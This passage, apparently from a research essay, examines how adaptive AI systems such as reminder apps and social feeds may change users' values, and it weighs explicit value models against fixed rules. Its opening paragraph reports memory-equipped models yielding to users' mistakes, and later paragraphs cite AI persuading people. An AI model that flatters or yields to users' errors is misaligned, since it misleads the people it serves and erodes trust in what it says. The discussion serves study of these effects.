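How a system stores its memories also matters. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) reports that models with memory systems gave in to users' mistakes more than models given the old conversations directly. Much of the increase came from the step that extracts notes from a conversation. The paper proposes including the assistant's side of the conversation or summarising the whole history. This suggests that notes on what the user said may leave out times when the assistant disagreed.

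A model that flatters a patient by repeating her opinions back to her may not change them, though it could make them harder to revise. Evidence that models can change people's opinions comes from experiments on persuasion. Tomašev and colleagues cite one in which GPT-4, given basic demographic facts about its opponents, was more persuasive than human debaters 64.4% of the time. In another, short conversations with an AI system reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months. Many people would welcome that change in Bob, but a system that served only his initial preferences could never attempt it.

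### Making the change visible

Supporters of adaptation can reply that every influential system changes its users, even one with a fixed reward. An app that sends everybody a neutral prompt may gradually lead them to believe that illness is something to hide. Its developers wouldn't notice, because nothing in the system represents what patients value. Carroll and colleagues similarly argue that leaving influence out of the model does more harm than good. They compare this omission to trying to make a hiring program fair by withholding applicants' race, which fails because race can be inferred from other data.

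Changing people is also the whole purpose of some systems. The ADAPT trial rewards its algorithm when people feel better about being active, and people join because they want to become more active. A rule against all influence would forbid such systems.

On this view, a system should keep an explicit model of each person's values. If the model records that a patient gave privacy 70% of the weight in January and 40% in June, she can see the change and object to it. A single reward fitted to everyone's clicks does not record how each person's values change.

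The experiments on X support the first part of the reply quite well, since a feed that pursued only engagement still changed opinions. But they don't show that explicit value models would do less harm. X's feed also adapted closely to each user's behaviour, so it is a poor example of what happens without adaptation.

Some evidence suggests that people can use explicit values to control a system. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, gave people a slider for each of 19 values and ranked their social media feeds accordingly. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, users could create feeds that reflected the values they had chosen. The order of these feeds was almost uncorrelated with the engagement algorithm's order (average rank correlation 0.06). But people recognised a feed built on one value 72.6% of the time and a feed built on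 several only 61.5% of the time. A patient might also find it hard to tell how a combination of weights affects her reminders.

Developers can also improve a feed without a model of each person's values. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes a two-month experiment with an algorithm that made very frequent posters and toxic posts less prominent. People saw less toxic content and enjoyed the platform as much as before. This suggests that designers can apply one rule to everybody and still know how it affects people, because here they chose which influence to reduce and then measured the result.

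An explicit value model also creates new risks. *Whose Values?* (2025), a study of how people express values on social media, warns that advertisers and campaigners could use the same information to target people by their values. Ranking posts by people's values could also leave them seeing mostly posts that share those values. The study suggests looking for values that people on both political sides hold, but says researchers still need to find out what those values are and whether they help.

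A record of changing weights also doesn't show what caused the change. The patient may care less about privacy in June because the app wore her down, because she has a kinder manager, or because she has told her colleagues about her illness. Researchers need to know what would have happened without the app, and they can't learn that from one patient's record.

The researchers could find out by extending the trial of reminders to several months and randomly dividing patients into three groups. One group would get only neutral prompts. In the second, the app would adapt to each patient's situation but keep using the weights she gave at the start. In the third, it would update those weights itself based on her evening satisfaction. The researchers would measure every patient's values before and after, with questions whose answers never reach the app. They would also ask each patient beforehand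 which changes in herself she would welcome, such as feeling less anxious about being seen with her medicine.

If both adaptive groups changed more than the group with neutral prompts, adaptation itself would be changing people. If only the group with the satisfaction reward changed more, the likely cause would be the reward and the weight updates, and developers could keep the adaptation without them. The patients' answers from the start would help show whether they had wanted the changes, although patients can be glad of a change they would once have refused.
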